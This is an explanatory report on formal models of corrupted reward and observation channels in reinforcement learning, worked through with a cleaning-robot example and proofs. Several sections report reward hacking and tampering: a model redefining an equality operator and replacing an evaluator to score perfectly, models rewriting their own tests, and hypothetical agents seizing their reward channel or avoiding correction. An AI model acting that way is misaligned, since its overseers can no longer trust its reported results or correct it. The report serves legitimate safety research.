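# Formal models of corrupted observation and reward channels in reinforcement learning

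## What it means for a reward or an observation to be corrupted

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns what to do from a numerical reward it receives as it acts. The reward may come from a sensor, a piece of code or a person pressing a button. Any of these can get it wrong, and an agent that is good at collecting reward may simply learn to collect reward given in error. Formal models of corrupted channels include these errors in the mathematical description of the learning problem. They make it possible to prove what an agent could still learn from bad signals, and which designs give it a reason to make the signals worse.

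### A cleaning robot

Suppose a robot looks after a kitchen and a bathroom. It can be in the kitchen, on the bathroom floor or in the shower, and each of the two floors is either clean or dirty, which makes twelve possible *states*. At every time step the robot picks an *action*: vacuum, move or stay put. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action (the Markov property). For example, vacuuming a dirty floor might clean it nine times in ten, and a clean floor sometimes gets dirty again by itself. The states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each state make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Here the reward is half a point for each clean floor.

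A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. For this robot, it could be a table with one action for each of the twelve states. To compare policies, we add up the rewards they collect, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The total, called the *return*, is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

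The robot may not see the whole state. If its camera shows only the room it is in, then from the kitchen it has to guess the state of the bathroom floor. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models this. The underlying process is the same, but the agent receives an observation that depends on the state, and its policy chooses actions based on the history of observations and actions so far. An observation is corrupted when its relation to the state differs from what the designer assumed, as when grease on the lens makes clean tiles look dirty. A partial observation is not necessarily corrupted, since a designer who knows what the camera leaves out can plan for it.

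### The reward and the reading of it

So far the robot has received its half points straight from the definition. An actual robot receives a reading, perhaps from a dust sensor and a few lines of code, and that reading may differ from the number the designers had in mind. The true reward, R, is what the designers want maximised, and the observed reward, R̂, is the number that reaches the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines the reward corruption problem as learning to optimise the true reward, at least approximately, from reward data that may be corrupt. The corruption function, C, turns R into R̂ and usually depends on the state.

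One of their examples fits the robot above. Standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that R̂ = 1 there however dirty the floors are. Staying in the shower forever brings an observed return of 10. Ordinary cleaning earns less because dirt keeps coming back. If cleaning averages a reward of 0.8 per step, its return is 8. A robot that maximises observed reward therefore stays in the shower, and the true reward falls to 0 as both floors get dirty.

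Reinforcement learning copes well with noisy readings. If the dust sensor is typically off by 0.2, too high as often as too low, the average of a hundred independent readings in the same state is off by only about 0.02, and a learner that keeps averaging converges on the true value. In the shower, every reading is 1, so more data only makes the robot surer of the wrong value. Everitt and colleagues express this statistically by saying that the observed reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true reward.

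Bias alone is not quite the trouble, though. Suppose R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a checker passes failures with probability ρ⁺ and rejects successes with probability ρ⁻, regardless of anything else about the attempt. The expected reading is then

ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)R.

With a false-positive rate of ρ⁺ = 0.2 and a false-negative rate of ρ⁻ = 0.4, failures receive an average reward of 0.2 and successes 0.6. Both averages are wrong, but success still scores higher, so the agent learns in the right direction from a weaker signal. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use this formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of language models that learn from automatic checkers, or verifiers. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The dangerous errors depend on something the agent can bring about, such as where it stands or which phrase it puts in its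 answer.

In a controlled experiment, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*) trained language models on sums of decimals and planted errors in the verifier. Moderate random flipping of verdicts slowed learning but left final performance much the same. So did rejecting correct answers in one particular format, since the models learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers that contained a particular word did more harm. When any answer containing "Certainly" passed, the models put the word at the front, went on to do mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". A low rate of false acceptances at the start of training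 did not prevent collapse.

Random error can also do harm. The same survey includes a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, and under a fixed training budget, random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. More data can often overcome random error, but in the shower example no amount of data from the same sensor helps.

### Bad specification and tampering

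The best-known example in the 2017 paper is a real case that involved no sensor failure. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress round the course. The team assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. If R measures finishing the race, then R is 0 in the lagoon while R̂ is high.

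Everitt and colleagues also consider a hypothetical agent that seizes its own reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward, which many authors call wireheading. They treat the boat, the shower and the seized channel as one problem. In each case, C makes R̂ much higher than R in some states, and an agent that sees only R̂ cannot tell a faulty sensor from a badly chosen score.

Reward misspecification and reward tampering need different fixes. The boat game's scoring code worked as written, but it measured something other than what the designers wanted. The agent gamed this misspecified reward, and the remedy is a better one. An agent that seizes its reward channel may have a perfectly good reward function, but its actions corrupt the process that computes or delivers the reward. This is tampering, and rewriting the reward function more carefully does little against it. *Does Self-Evaluation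 Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws the same practical distinction, calling for better objectives to address misspecification and, to address wireheading, architectures in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

If tampering means corruption caused by the agent's own actions, regardless of intent, then the shower robot also tampers, even if it first rolled into the shower by chance. In *REALab*, which describes a simulation platform for studying tampering, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They instead measure how much corruption occurs.

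Usage has narrowed since 2017. The 2017 paper applies "corruption" to both gamed and tampered rewards. Kumar and colleagues consider only tampering and assume that the feedback represents what the designer wants until something interferes with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also leaves out misspecification in general. Readers have to keep track of which sense is meant, because an agent with no reason to tamper may still game its reward, for example by circling in the lagoon.

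Tampering and gaming both occur in the training of coding models, where the reward comes from running tests on the model's code. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known exploits that include editing or deleting the tests, which is tampering, and writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, which is gaming. Serious tampering has become possible since 2021, when Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the capability for it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's model o3 redefined the equality operator so that the scoring function's comparison always returned true. In another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that returned a perfect score. Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of what a race was for, o3 could recognise that it was departing from the user's intention.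 When METR asked whether one of its cheating plans matched that intention, it answered no all ten times.

METR tested finished models, which received no reward for those scores, so its evidence about training is indirect. Wu and Tang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They gave two small language models write access to their tests during training, without prompting them to use it, and both learned to rewrite the tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports how the newest commercial models did on a benchmark by the startup Gray Swan, which defines reward hacking broadly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, and several other companies' models at double-digit rates.

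### Changing the rule or changing what goes into it

Tampering takes two forms. The cleaning robot could alter the code that converts dust readings into reward, so that every reading yields 1. Or it could leave the code alone and tape a picture of a spotless floor over the camera that supplies the code's input. Everitt and colleagues call the first *reward-function tampering*, and this report calls the second *input tampering*. In their hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The extreme case is the "delusion box", an apparatus through which an agent controls all the input to its reward function.

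Reward-function tampering also includes interfering with how people correct or train the reward function. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that permanently sets the reward to the maximum. Avoiding correction also counts, even if the agent never changes its code. For example, a robot whose code wrongly rewards dirty floors might avoid its owner so that nobody can fix it.

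Neither form of tampering has a precise boundary. A robot changes its camera's picture whenever it turns round, and this doesn't count as tampering, so input tampering has to mean a change outside some intended range. For reward functions, someone must likewise specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and under what conditions it was supposed to operate. A standard MDP includes neither specification, and Everitt and colleagues accept that one therefore cannot tell from the MDP alone whether an agent is tampering with its reward function.

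Tampering with a reward function and tampering with its input can create different incentives, even when both give the agent the same wrong number. A robot that covers a camera it shares with its reward function also blinds itself, and it may need the view to go on collecting reward. Rewriting the reward function's code leaves the robot's view intact, as does covering a camera that only the reward function uses. For measuring the damage, however, the distinction seems not to matter. Kumar and colleagues argue similarly that if the observed feedback is identical, changing the function is no different from changing its output at every step.

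### When the channel is secure

Textbook reinforcement learning rules all this out by assuming that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, whatever the agent does. Kumar and colleagues call this the *secure feedback assumption*, and they separate it from the assumption that feedback is *accurate*, meaning that the number the designers supply represents what they want. The boat race violates only the accuracy assumption.

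The split applies to training language models with verifiers, where Gupta and Joshi find four sources of error: wrong reference answers, mistakes in extracting the model's answer, faults in the checker, and access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. Only the last makes the feedback insecure, so a team that prevented all tampering could still train on wrong reference answers.

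The assumption of security is often reasonable. In most simulators, the reward channel is separate from the simulated world, so no action inside the game can tamper with it. A robotics laboratory can keep the robot physically apart from the machines that compute its reward. Learning from a fixed dataset is safer still, because the feedback exists before the agent acts. But none of these setups guarantees security. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent might use to set its own score. Kumar and colleagues expect real systems trained on stored data to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which would again let the agent's actions influence its feedback.

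The assumption is weakest when the task requires the agent to interact with the source of its feedback. For example, a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings also influences that user all day. It might steer the user towards addictive games, because someone who wants only those is easy to satisfy and rates the assistant highly. Keeping the assistant away from the user would protect the ratings from this influence, but the assistant could then no longer do its job.

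The designer of a system with an insecure reward or observation channel has to model that insecurity. They first write down where the corruption enters and what it may depend on, then check whether any agent could learn the true reward R from the signals that remain. If none could, they can add feedback that reaches the agent by another route, or limit how hard the agent optimises. Next, they work out whether the agent gains by tampering, and which objective and learning rule would remove that gain. Finally, they run the agent in a simulation where it is free to tamper.

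## Choosing a model of the corruption

An MDP with a single reward function cannot represent a corrupted reward, because it has no separate true reward to compare it with. A model of corruption needs a true signal, an observed signal and a rule that connects them. Published models differ in which signals can be corrupted, what the rule can depend on, and whether anyone chooses the errors deliberately.

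### The corrupt reward MDP

The simplest of these models adds one function to an ordinary MDP. Everitt and colleagues define a *corrupt reward MDP*, or CRMDP, as a tuple

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, C⟩.

The finite sets S and A hold the states and actions, T the transition probabilities, and 𝓡 the possible reward values, all between 0 and 1. The addition is C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns an observed one:

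R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

Each state has its own rule, which the subscript indicates. In an uncorrupted state, the rule returns its input unchanged (r ↦ r). In the shower, it returns 1 for every r.

For a numerical example, we use a smaller version of the cleaning robot's house, with the kitchen, the bathroom and the shower in a row. At each step the robot can stay or move to a neighbouring room, and its moves always succeed. We give each room a fixed reward for the cleaning the robot can do there, instead of tracking the dirt. The reward values come from a gridworld in the same paper.

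| State | True reward R | Corruption C_s | Observed reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | r ↦ r | 0.9 |
| Bathroom | 0.1 | r ↦ r | 0.1 |
| Shower | 0 | r ↦ 1 | 1 |

The robot starts in the bathroom. If it maximises R̂, it steps into the shower and stays there. After t steps it has observed a total reward of 0.1 + t, but its true total is still 0.1. A robot that had gone to the kitchen and stayed would have a true total of 0.1 + 0.9t.

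The difference between the two true totals, 0.9t, is the *regret* of maximising R̂. In general, let G_t(μ, π, s₀) be the true reward that policy π can expect to collect by time t in the CRMDP μ, starting from s₀. Then

Reg(μ, π, s₀, t) = max_π′ G_t(μ, π′, s₀) − G_t(μ, π, s₀),

where the maximum is over all policies, including those built with full knowledge of μ. There is no discount factor, so a loss that never stops keeps adding up. After 100 steps the robot in the shower has a regret of 90, and no policy in this house does worse.

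Everitt and colleagues point out that the tuple could list R̂ instead of C. For a given R, the two describe the same readings, but C also specifies what the agent would have seen if the true reward had been different. The shower's rule sends every reward to 1, so a reading taken there carries no information about R. The rule r ↦ 1 − r would also produce badly wrong readings, but an agent that knew the rule could recover the true reward from them.

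### What the agent does not know

The agent sees its state and the observed reward R̂ at every step, and it can base its next action on the whole history of states, observed rewards and actions. It does not see the true reward R or the corruption function C, and it may not know the transition function T. Everitt and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a *class* of CRMDPs, built from sets of possible transition, true reward and corruption functions. The agent knows the class but not which member it is in. The *worst-case regret* of a policy is its highest regret over all members of the class.

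Suppose the robot has visited all three rooms and read 0.9, 0.1 and 1. The reading of 1 could come from the short circuit, or the shower could really be worth 1, perhaps because the owner badly wants it scrubbed. If the class contains only these two possibilities, settling in the shower gives a regret of 0.9 per step in the short-circuit case and none in the other. Settling in the kitchen has a much better worst case, a regret of 0.1 per step. A robot that chooses at random at the start, picking the shower with probability 0.1 and the kitchen otherwise, does slightly better still, with an expected regret of 0.09 per step in both cases.

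The class could also include a house where the shower's reading is correct and the kitchen's true reward is 0, since this fits the same readings. An agent that settles in the kitchen could then lose 1 per step, and one that settles in the shower could lose 0.9. Even the best random choice between them has a worst-case loss of about 0.47. These figures are worse only because the designer has ruled out less. If the designer knows that the kitchen is a safe state, the earlier figures apply again. A limit q on the number of corrupt states would rule out other houses, such as those where all three readings are wrong.

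A Bayesian modeller would replace the class with probabilities, treating R as a hidden variable and the readings as evidence about it. This requires a likelihood, the probability of each reading given the true reward. Kumar and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn the likelihood from data, because it never sees the true reward. The designer must specify it correctly in advance, and an agent may exploit any mistake. Many common likelihoods also ignore the state, even though only the state matters in the shower example.

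### Feedback of other kinds

A CRMDP delivers one number, about the state that the agent is in. People also teach by demonstrating a task or rating a proposed action, and those signals can be wrong too. Kumar and colleagues generalise the CRMDP to a *corrupt feedback MDP*, or CFMDP:

(S, A, 𝒟, 𝒦, p, T, R, γ, C).

Here 𝒦 is the set of queries that the agent can send, 𝒟 is the set of possible answers, and p gives the probabilities of the starting states. The true reward R now depends on the state and the action. At time t the agent is in state S_t, takes action A_t and sends a query K_t to a feedback provider, which may be a person or a program. The provider's answer is

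D_{t+1} = φ(S_t, K_t),

where φ is the *feedback function*. The action meanwhile takes the world to a new state, S_{t+1}, and the agent receives

D̂_{t+1} = C(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).

The provider's answer describes the state before the action, but the corruption depends on the state after it. An action can therefore corrupt the answer to a query sent in the same step.

The tuple deliberately excludes φ. In an ordinary MDP, reward both defines how well a policy performs the task and provides the signal that the agent learns from. Kumar and colleagues argue that these two roles have to be separated once the agent can influence the signal. An *environment designer* sets the task, including R and C. An *agent designer* then chooses φ and a learning algorithm, and tries to get a high return as measured by R. The agent designer may know R perfectly but have no secure way to communicate it to the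 agent.

This separation allows a fair comparison between, for example, an agent that learns from demonstrations and one that learns from ratings, because both can face the same CFMDP and be scored with the same R. It also avoids a problem that Kumar and colleagues see in AI Safety Gridworlds, an earlier set of test environments. These environments supply one reward for training and another measure for evaluation, and it is unclear how an agent that maximises the reward should come to maximise the other measure.

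However, an agent designer who knows R could get around the problem by building the best policy directly into the agent, with no learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing each design on a whole class of tasks and telling the feedback provider, but not the agent, which task it is. The agent then has to work out the task from feedback that it might corrupt.

The shower robot is easy to recast as a CFMDP. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that ordinary reward learning is the special case where the query is the action taken, the answer is a number and φ = R. Let R(s, a) be the value of the room that action a leads to. When the robot steps from the bathroom into the shower, the provider's answer is 0. By the time the answer arrives, the robot is standing in the shower and reads the answer as 1.

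The query can also concern an action that the robot does not take. Suppose it steps into the shower while asking about a move to the kitchen. The true answer is 0.9, but the robot reads 1 if the short circuit overwrites every signal with 1, and 1.9 if the short circuit adds 1 to every signal. With ordinary reward feedback, the robot could never tell these two faults apart, because both turn the shower's 0 into 1. But adding 1 keeps the kitchen ahead of the shower, 1.9 to 1, while overwriting makes both read 1.

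Uesato and colleagues assume additive corruption, C(s, k, d) = d + c_s, where the offset c_s depends on the state but not on the query. They choose this form because it is simple and ordinary algorithms fail even under it, and they accept that it excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. A designer who relies on their results has to check whether the actual fault shifts all answers in a given state by the same amount. The short circuit in the original story does not meet this condition, because it fixes the reading at 1.

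### Where the error enters

CRMDPs and CFMDPs both corrupt a signal after the provider has produced it. With input tampering, such as the picture of a spotless floor taped over the camera, the error enters earlier. A CFMDP cannot express this directly because φ always receives the true state.

The modeller can work round the problem by recording the picture in the state and letting C return the score of a spotless floor. This reproduces the readings, but C now depends on the choice of φ, because the picture would not mislead an owner who walks in and looks at the floor. In a similar example from Kumar and colleagues, a supervisor who reads inaccurate news may approve of actions that they would reject if they knew better, while a reward based on their bank balance stays accurate. One corruption function can in principle cover both kinds of feedback if the state records which kind is in use.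 Specifying that function correctly is hard, because the states of a CFMDP have no internal structure that would show how the feedback is made. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation platform, REALab, the corruption follows from the simulated physics instead.

The robot's view of the world may also be wrong. A CRMDP agent always knows its true state, and Everitt and colleagues list hidden or corrupted state signals as an open question. This gap is serious because everything a CRMDP agent can learn about corruption is tied to particular states. The robot gains little from knowing that readings in the shower are worthless if it cannot tell when it is in the shower.

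The same list of open questions includes corruption functions that change over time or that the agent can influence, for example by building a delusion box around itself. Some of these cases can be handled by enlarging the set of states. Suppose one visit to the shower breaks the robot's sensor, so that it reads 1 in every room from then on. If each state includes both the room and whether the sensor still works, C is again a fixed function of the state.

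Enlarging the model makes three of the robot's five reachable states corrupt, up from one in three, which weakens any guarantee that relies on corrupt states being rare. Since a CRMDP agent sees its full state, the enlarged model also lets the robot see whether its sensor works, which is a strong assumption.

Finally, the modeller must decide whether anyone is causing the errors on purpose. In a CRMDP or a CFMDP nobody is. C is a fixed rule, like the wiring in the shower, and the robot triggers or avoids the corruption depending on where it goes. Both models are therefore suitable for tampering. Worst-case regret does introduce a kind of opponent, who picks the member of the class that is worst for the agent's policy. But this opponent chooses once, before the robot starts, and cannot react to what happens later. To represent an attacker who acts during the run, the modeller needs a different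 model and some limit on what the attacker can do, such as a budget for the total change to the rewards or a list of permitted corruptions.

### An attacker who alters observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models corruption with a *state-adversarial MDP*, in which an adversary replaces the true state s with a false report and the agent chooses its action from that report. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state and the action. The adversary tries to make the agent's return as low as possible, but it must choose the report from a set B(s), which usually contains states close to s, such as GPS positions within the receiver's margin of error. A POMDP does not capture this adversary, because it fixes the observation probabilities in advance, while the adversary adapts its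 reports to the agent's policy.

In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues let an adversary misreport every state. The policy that is optimal without interference then earns no reward, while acting at random earns some.

A variant of the usual dynamic programming computes the most damaging adversary for any given policy. Finding the best policy is harder. That policy may have to choose its actions at random, and sometimes no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, because doing better from one state means doing worse from another.

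Zhang and colleagues do give an upper bound on the damage. The loss in return is at most α times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false report can cause, measured by total variation distance, with

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|.

If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is 182. The return cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when false reports shift less than about 5.5% of the probability. The bound is mainly useful as motivation for a training penalty that keeps the policy's behaviour similar in neighbouring states. In experiments on ten environments, this penalty made agents considerably more robust.

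An agent with a memory can sometimes detect a false observation. In the three-room house, a robot that knows it was in the kitchen and moved one room along can infer that it is in the bathroom, even if its camera shows the shower. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether using the history would guarantee a policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) use the counterexample from 2020 to prove that it does not, in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*.

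If the probabilities of the starting states are known, however, the agent has a best strategy against the worst adversary, and Kaplowitz and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates it. They split each time step in two, so that the adversary first picks a report and the agent then acts. This turns the problem into a type of game for which a solver already exists. They tested the method on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking twelve steps ahead.

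State-adversarial MDPs cover the false state signals that CRMDPs leave out, but they assume that the reward is uncorrupted and that an adversary chooses the false signals. A robot with grease on its lens can use a policy built for this worst case, but it may earn less reward because of protection it does not need.

### Rewards that are missing

Sometimes the agent gets no reward signal, because the owner is out or the sensors cover only part of the house. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by adding a *monitor* to the environment, with its own states and actions. The environment always produces a true reward, but the agent sees only what the monitor passes on, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning no reward was observed. The monitor's output can depend on its state and on what the agent does, such as pressing a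 button to ask for feedback. The monitor also has its own reward, which might be −0.2 for each request, and the agent aims to maximise the sum of the two true rewards.

The monitor affects what the agent sees but not its score on the task. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill still counts. An agent that treats ⊥ as 0 learns that it can escape penalties by staying unmonitored, so the learning rule alone gives it a reason to avoid supervision.

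The general definition allows a monitor that reports false numbers, but *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a *truthful* monitor, so that R̂ is always either R or ⊥. This assumption is the crucial difference from a CRMDP. If the short circuit blanked the robot's sensor instead of fixing its reading at 1, the robot would know that it had learned nothing about the shower.

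Their algorithm first tries hard to observe every reward, then assumes that any reward it has never seen has the lowest possible value. With a blank sensor in the shower, the robot would settle in the kitchen and lose at most 0.1 per step. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes close to the best worst-case policy after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the first such bound for monitored MDPs. If the sensor were stuck at 1, the robot would go back to the shower, because the algorithm assumes the lowest value only for rewards it has never seen.

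Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem *unsolvable* if no single policy is optimal for every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. The house with the blank sensor is unsolvable because the shower's reward might exceed the kitchen's 0.9. If the kitchen's reward were 1, the house would be solvable even though the robot never sees the shower's reward.

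They also show that some formally unsolvable problems are manageable in practice. They trained a neural network to predict the rewards the agent could not see from those it could, in a simulation where a robot waters eight plants. The robot reached near-optimal performance in some of these cases. In others, the network extrapolated wrongly, and the robot did harm where nobody was monitoring it. They address this by training several reward models and optimising for the average of the most pessimistic ones. They still assume that every reward the agent sees is true.

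### Matching the model to the problem

| Model | What may be wrong | Who or what causes it | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRMDP | The reward for the current state | A fixed rule that the agent sets off by entering a corrupt state | Its true state, R̂ and the class of possible CRMDPs |
| CFMDP | Any feedback, after the provider has given it | A fixed rule that depends on the state the agent's action leads to | Its true state, its query and the observed feedback |
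| State-adversarial MDP | The agent's view of its state | An attacker who knows the true state and chooses from a permitted set | A state report that may be false |
| Monitored MDP | Nothing, if the monitor is truthful, but rewards may be missing | A monitor that the agent may be able to influence | Its true state, the monitor's state and which rewards are missing |

Several of these errors can occur in one system. A CRMDP may be enough for a coding model that can edit its own tests, if the state includes the test files. If people also rate the model's proposed edits, the designer needs the queries of a CFMDP. A test run that crashes without a result is a missing reward, and false instructions planted in the documentation are an attack on the model's observations.

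Models exist for some of these mixtures. Parisi and colleagues note that a monitored MDP can also have hidden states, and Kaplowitz and colleagues cite work on attackers who manipulate states, observations, actions and rewards. But each extra kind of error enlarges the class of worlds that fit the agent's data. In the three-room house, allowing one more possibility raised the lowest achievable worst-case regret from 0.09 to 0.47 per step.

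## Checking whether the true reward can be learned at all

Once the designer has written down a model of the corruption, they can check whether any agent could work out R from the data it will get. Sometimes a line of algebra is enough to recover R. In other problems, two worlds with different true rewards produce exactly the same data, so no learning algorithm can tell which one it is in.

### Correcting for known error rates

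Take again the checker with a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b (ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ earlier), and suppose that the designer knows both rates and that they are the same in every state. Its average reading is a for failures and 1 − b for successes. Subtracting a moves the first average to 0, and dividing by the distance between the two moves the second to 1. The result,

(R̂ − a)/(1 − a − b),

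is an unbiased estimate of R, meaning that its expected value equals R.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, each pass counts as 2 and each rejection as −0.5. A success passes six times in ten, so its average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. A failure passes two times in ten, so its average is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.

The correction increases variance. A pass and a rejection are now 2.5 apart instead of 1, so the agent needs about six times as many readings to match the precision of a raw average. If a + b were 0.9, it would need a hundred times as many. At a + b = 1, successes and failures pass equally often, so the readings carry no information about R.

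In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) adapted this correction from work on mislabelled training data. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy when it uses corrected rewards. Their bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(1 − a − b)². For rewards with more than two levels, they put the probability of each reading given each true reward in a matrix and invert the matrix. They can also estimate unknown error rates from repeated readings of the same state and action, but only if the true reward there never varies, because otherwise the agent could not tell a varying reward from a faulty reading.

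The correction only shifts and rescales the readings, so an agent choosing between one-step options ranks them the same way with or without it. It matters when readings add up over time. Suppose a robot's task ends as soon as it succeeds. With the rates above, finishing gives an average reading of 0.6 once, while delaying for four steps gives an average total of 0.8. After the correction, delaying is worth 0 on average, so finishing is the better choice.

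Group relative policy optimisation, a common method for training language models, almost entirely cancels a correction applied to the rewards beforehand. It subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same question and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any shift or rescaling. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, therefore use the corrected values in the update without that normalisation. They also give a version that needs only b, which weights the update for a passed answer by b and for a rejected one by b − 1. These weights average to zero for true successes and to −(1 − a − b) for failures, so the expected update points in the same direction as with a perfect checker. In maths training with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both methods came close to the results of error-free rewards.

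*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of the same training method, the sign of 1 − a − b decides what happens to wrong answers: they die out if it is positive, take over if it is negative, and drift if it is zero. The experiments collected by Gupta and Joshi mostly fit this result. One model trained with the rewards of 40% of its questions flipped, which makes 1 − a − b equal to 0.2, still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% without flips. But the sign does not fully determine performance. In a coding experiment with 1 − a − b fixed at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful passes, compared with 20.8 for clean training.

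### When the rates vary from state to state

The correction fails for the cleaning robot in the shower, where the short circuit marks everything as a success. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the robot values the shower at 2, while a real success elsewhere averages 1, so the correction makes the shower look even better. Using the shower's own rates, a = 1 and b = 0, doesn't help either, because the formula then divides by zero.

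The designer usually would not know the shower's rates and could not learn them from readings alone. Suppose the robot passes 60% of the time in some state. It may succeed there, with b equal to 0.4, or fail there, with a equal to 0.6. Both explanations predict the same readings, however long the robot stays.

Real checkers have error rates that vary like this. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model it was judging got stronger. Training can also change the rates quickly. When Egashira and colleagues had their verifier accept near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 training steps, so a correction based on the initial rate would soon have been out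 of date.

Averages can also hide the problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines models trained on code tests that pass some faulty programs. Overall, the tests still distinguished correct programs from faulty ones, and wrong answers did not become more common. But in one run, nearly half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

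The correction can still work when error rates vary. Cai and colleagues tested a checker that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, with a = 0.2 throughout. Uncorrected training lowered a small model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. But no format in this test earned extra credit for wrong answers, so the model had no equivalent of the shower to find. They also show that their method leaves a bias in the update when errors depend on features of the answer other than its correctness.

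### The no-free-lunch theorem

The state with a 60% pass rate had two explanations with opposite true rewards. Everitt and colleagues build a general theorem on this idea. Take a class of CRMDPs that includes every true reward function with values on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

Reg(𝓜, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max_π′ Reg(𝓜, π′, s₀, t),

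where Reg(𝓜, …) is the worst-case regret over the class 𝓜. In other words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each world μ with a twin, μ⁻, that has the same transitions but inverts both the true reward and the corruption:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The twin belongs to the class because the class contains all reward and corruption functions, and because 1 − r is on the grid whenever r is. Its observed reward is

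C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

the same as in μ. The two inversions cancel, so the agent sees the same states and readings with the same probabilities in both worlds. It therefore behaves in the same way in both.

The true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Leaving out the starting state, whose reward is the same for every policy, the two true totals add up to t:

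G_t(μ, π, s₀) + G_t(μ⁻, π, s₀) = t.

Let M be the highest total that any policy can reach in μ, and m the lowest. Because each policy's totals in μ and the twin add up to t, the highest total in the twin is t − m. If π's total in μ is G, its regret is M − G in μ and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin. These regrets add up to M − m whatever π does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. For the μ with the largest M − m, that difference is the most regret any policy can have anywhere in the class, so π's worst-case regret is at least half of that maximum, which proves the theorem.

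The three-room house shows the trade-off. In its twin, the true reward is 0.1 in the kitchen, 0.9 in the bathroom and 1 in the shower. The kitchen and bathroom sensors report 1 − r, where r is the true reward, and the shower sensor still reports 1.

| Where the robot settles | Reading in both worlds | Regret per step in the house | Regret per step in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
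| Bathroom | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Shower | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 0.9. Whatever the robot gains in one world it loses in the other.

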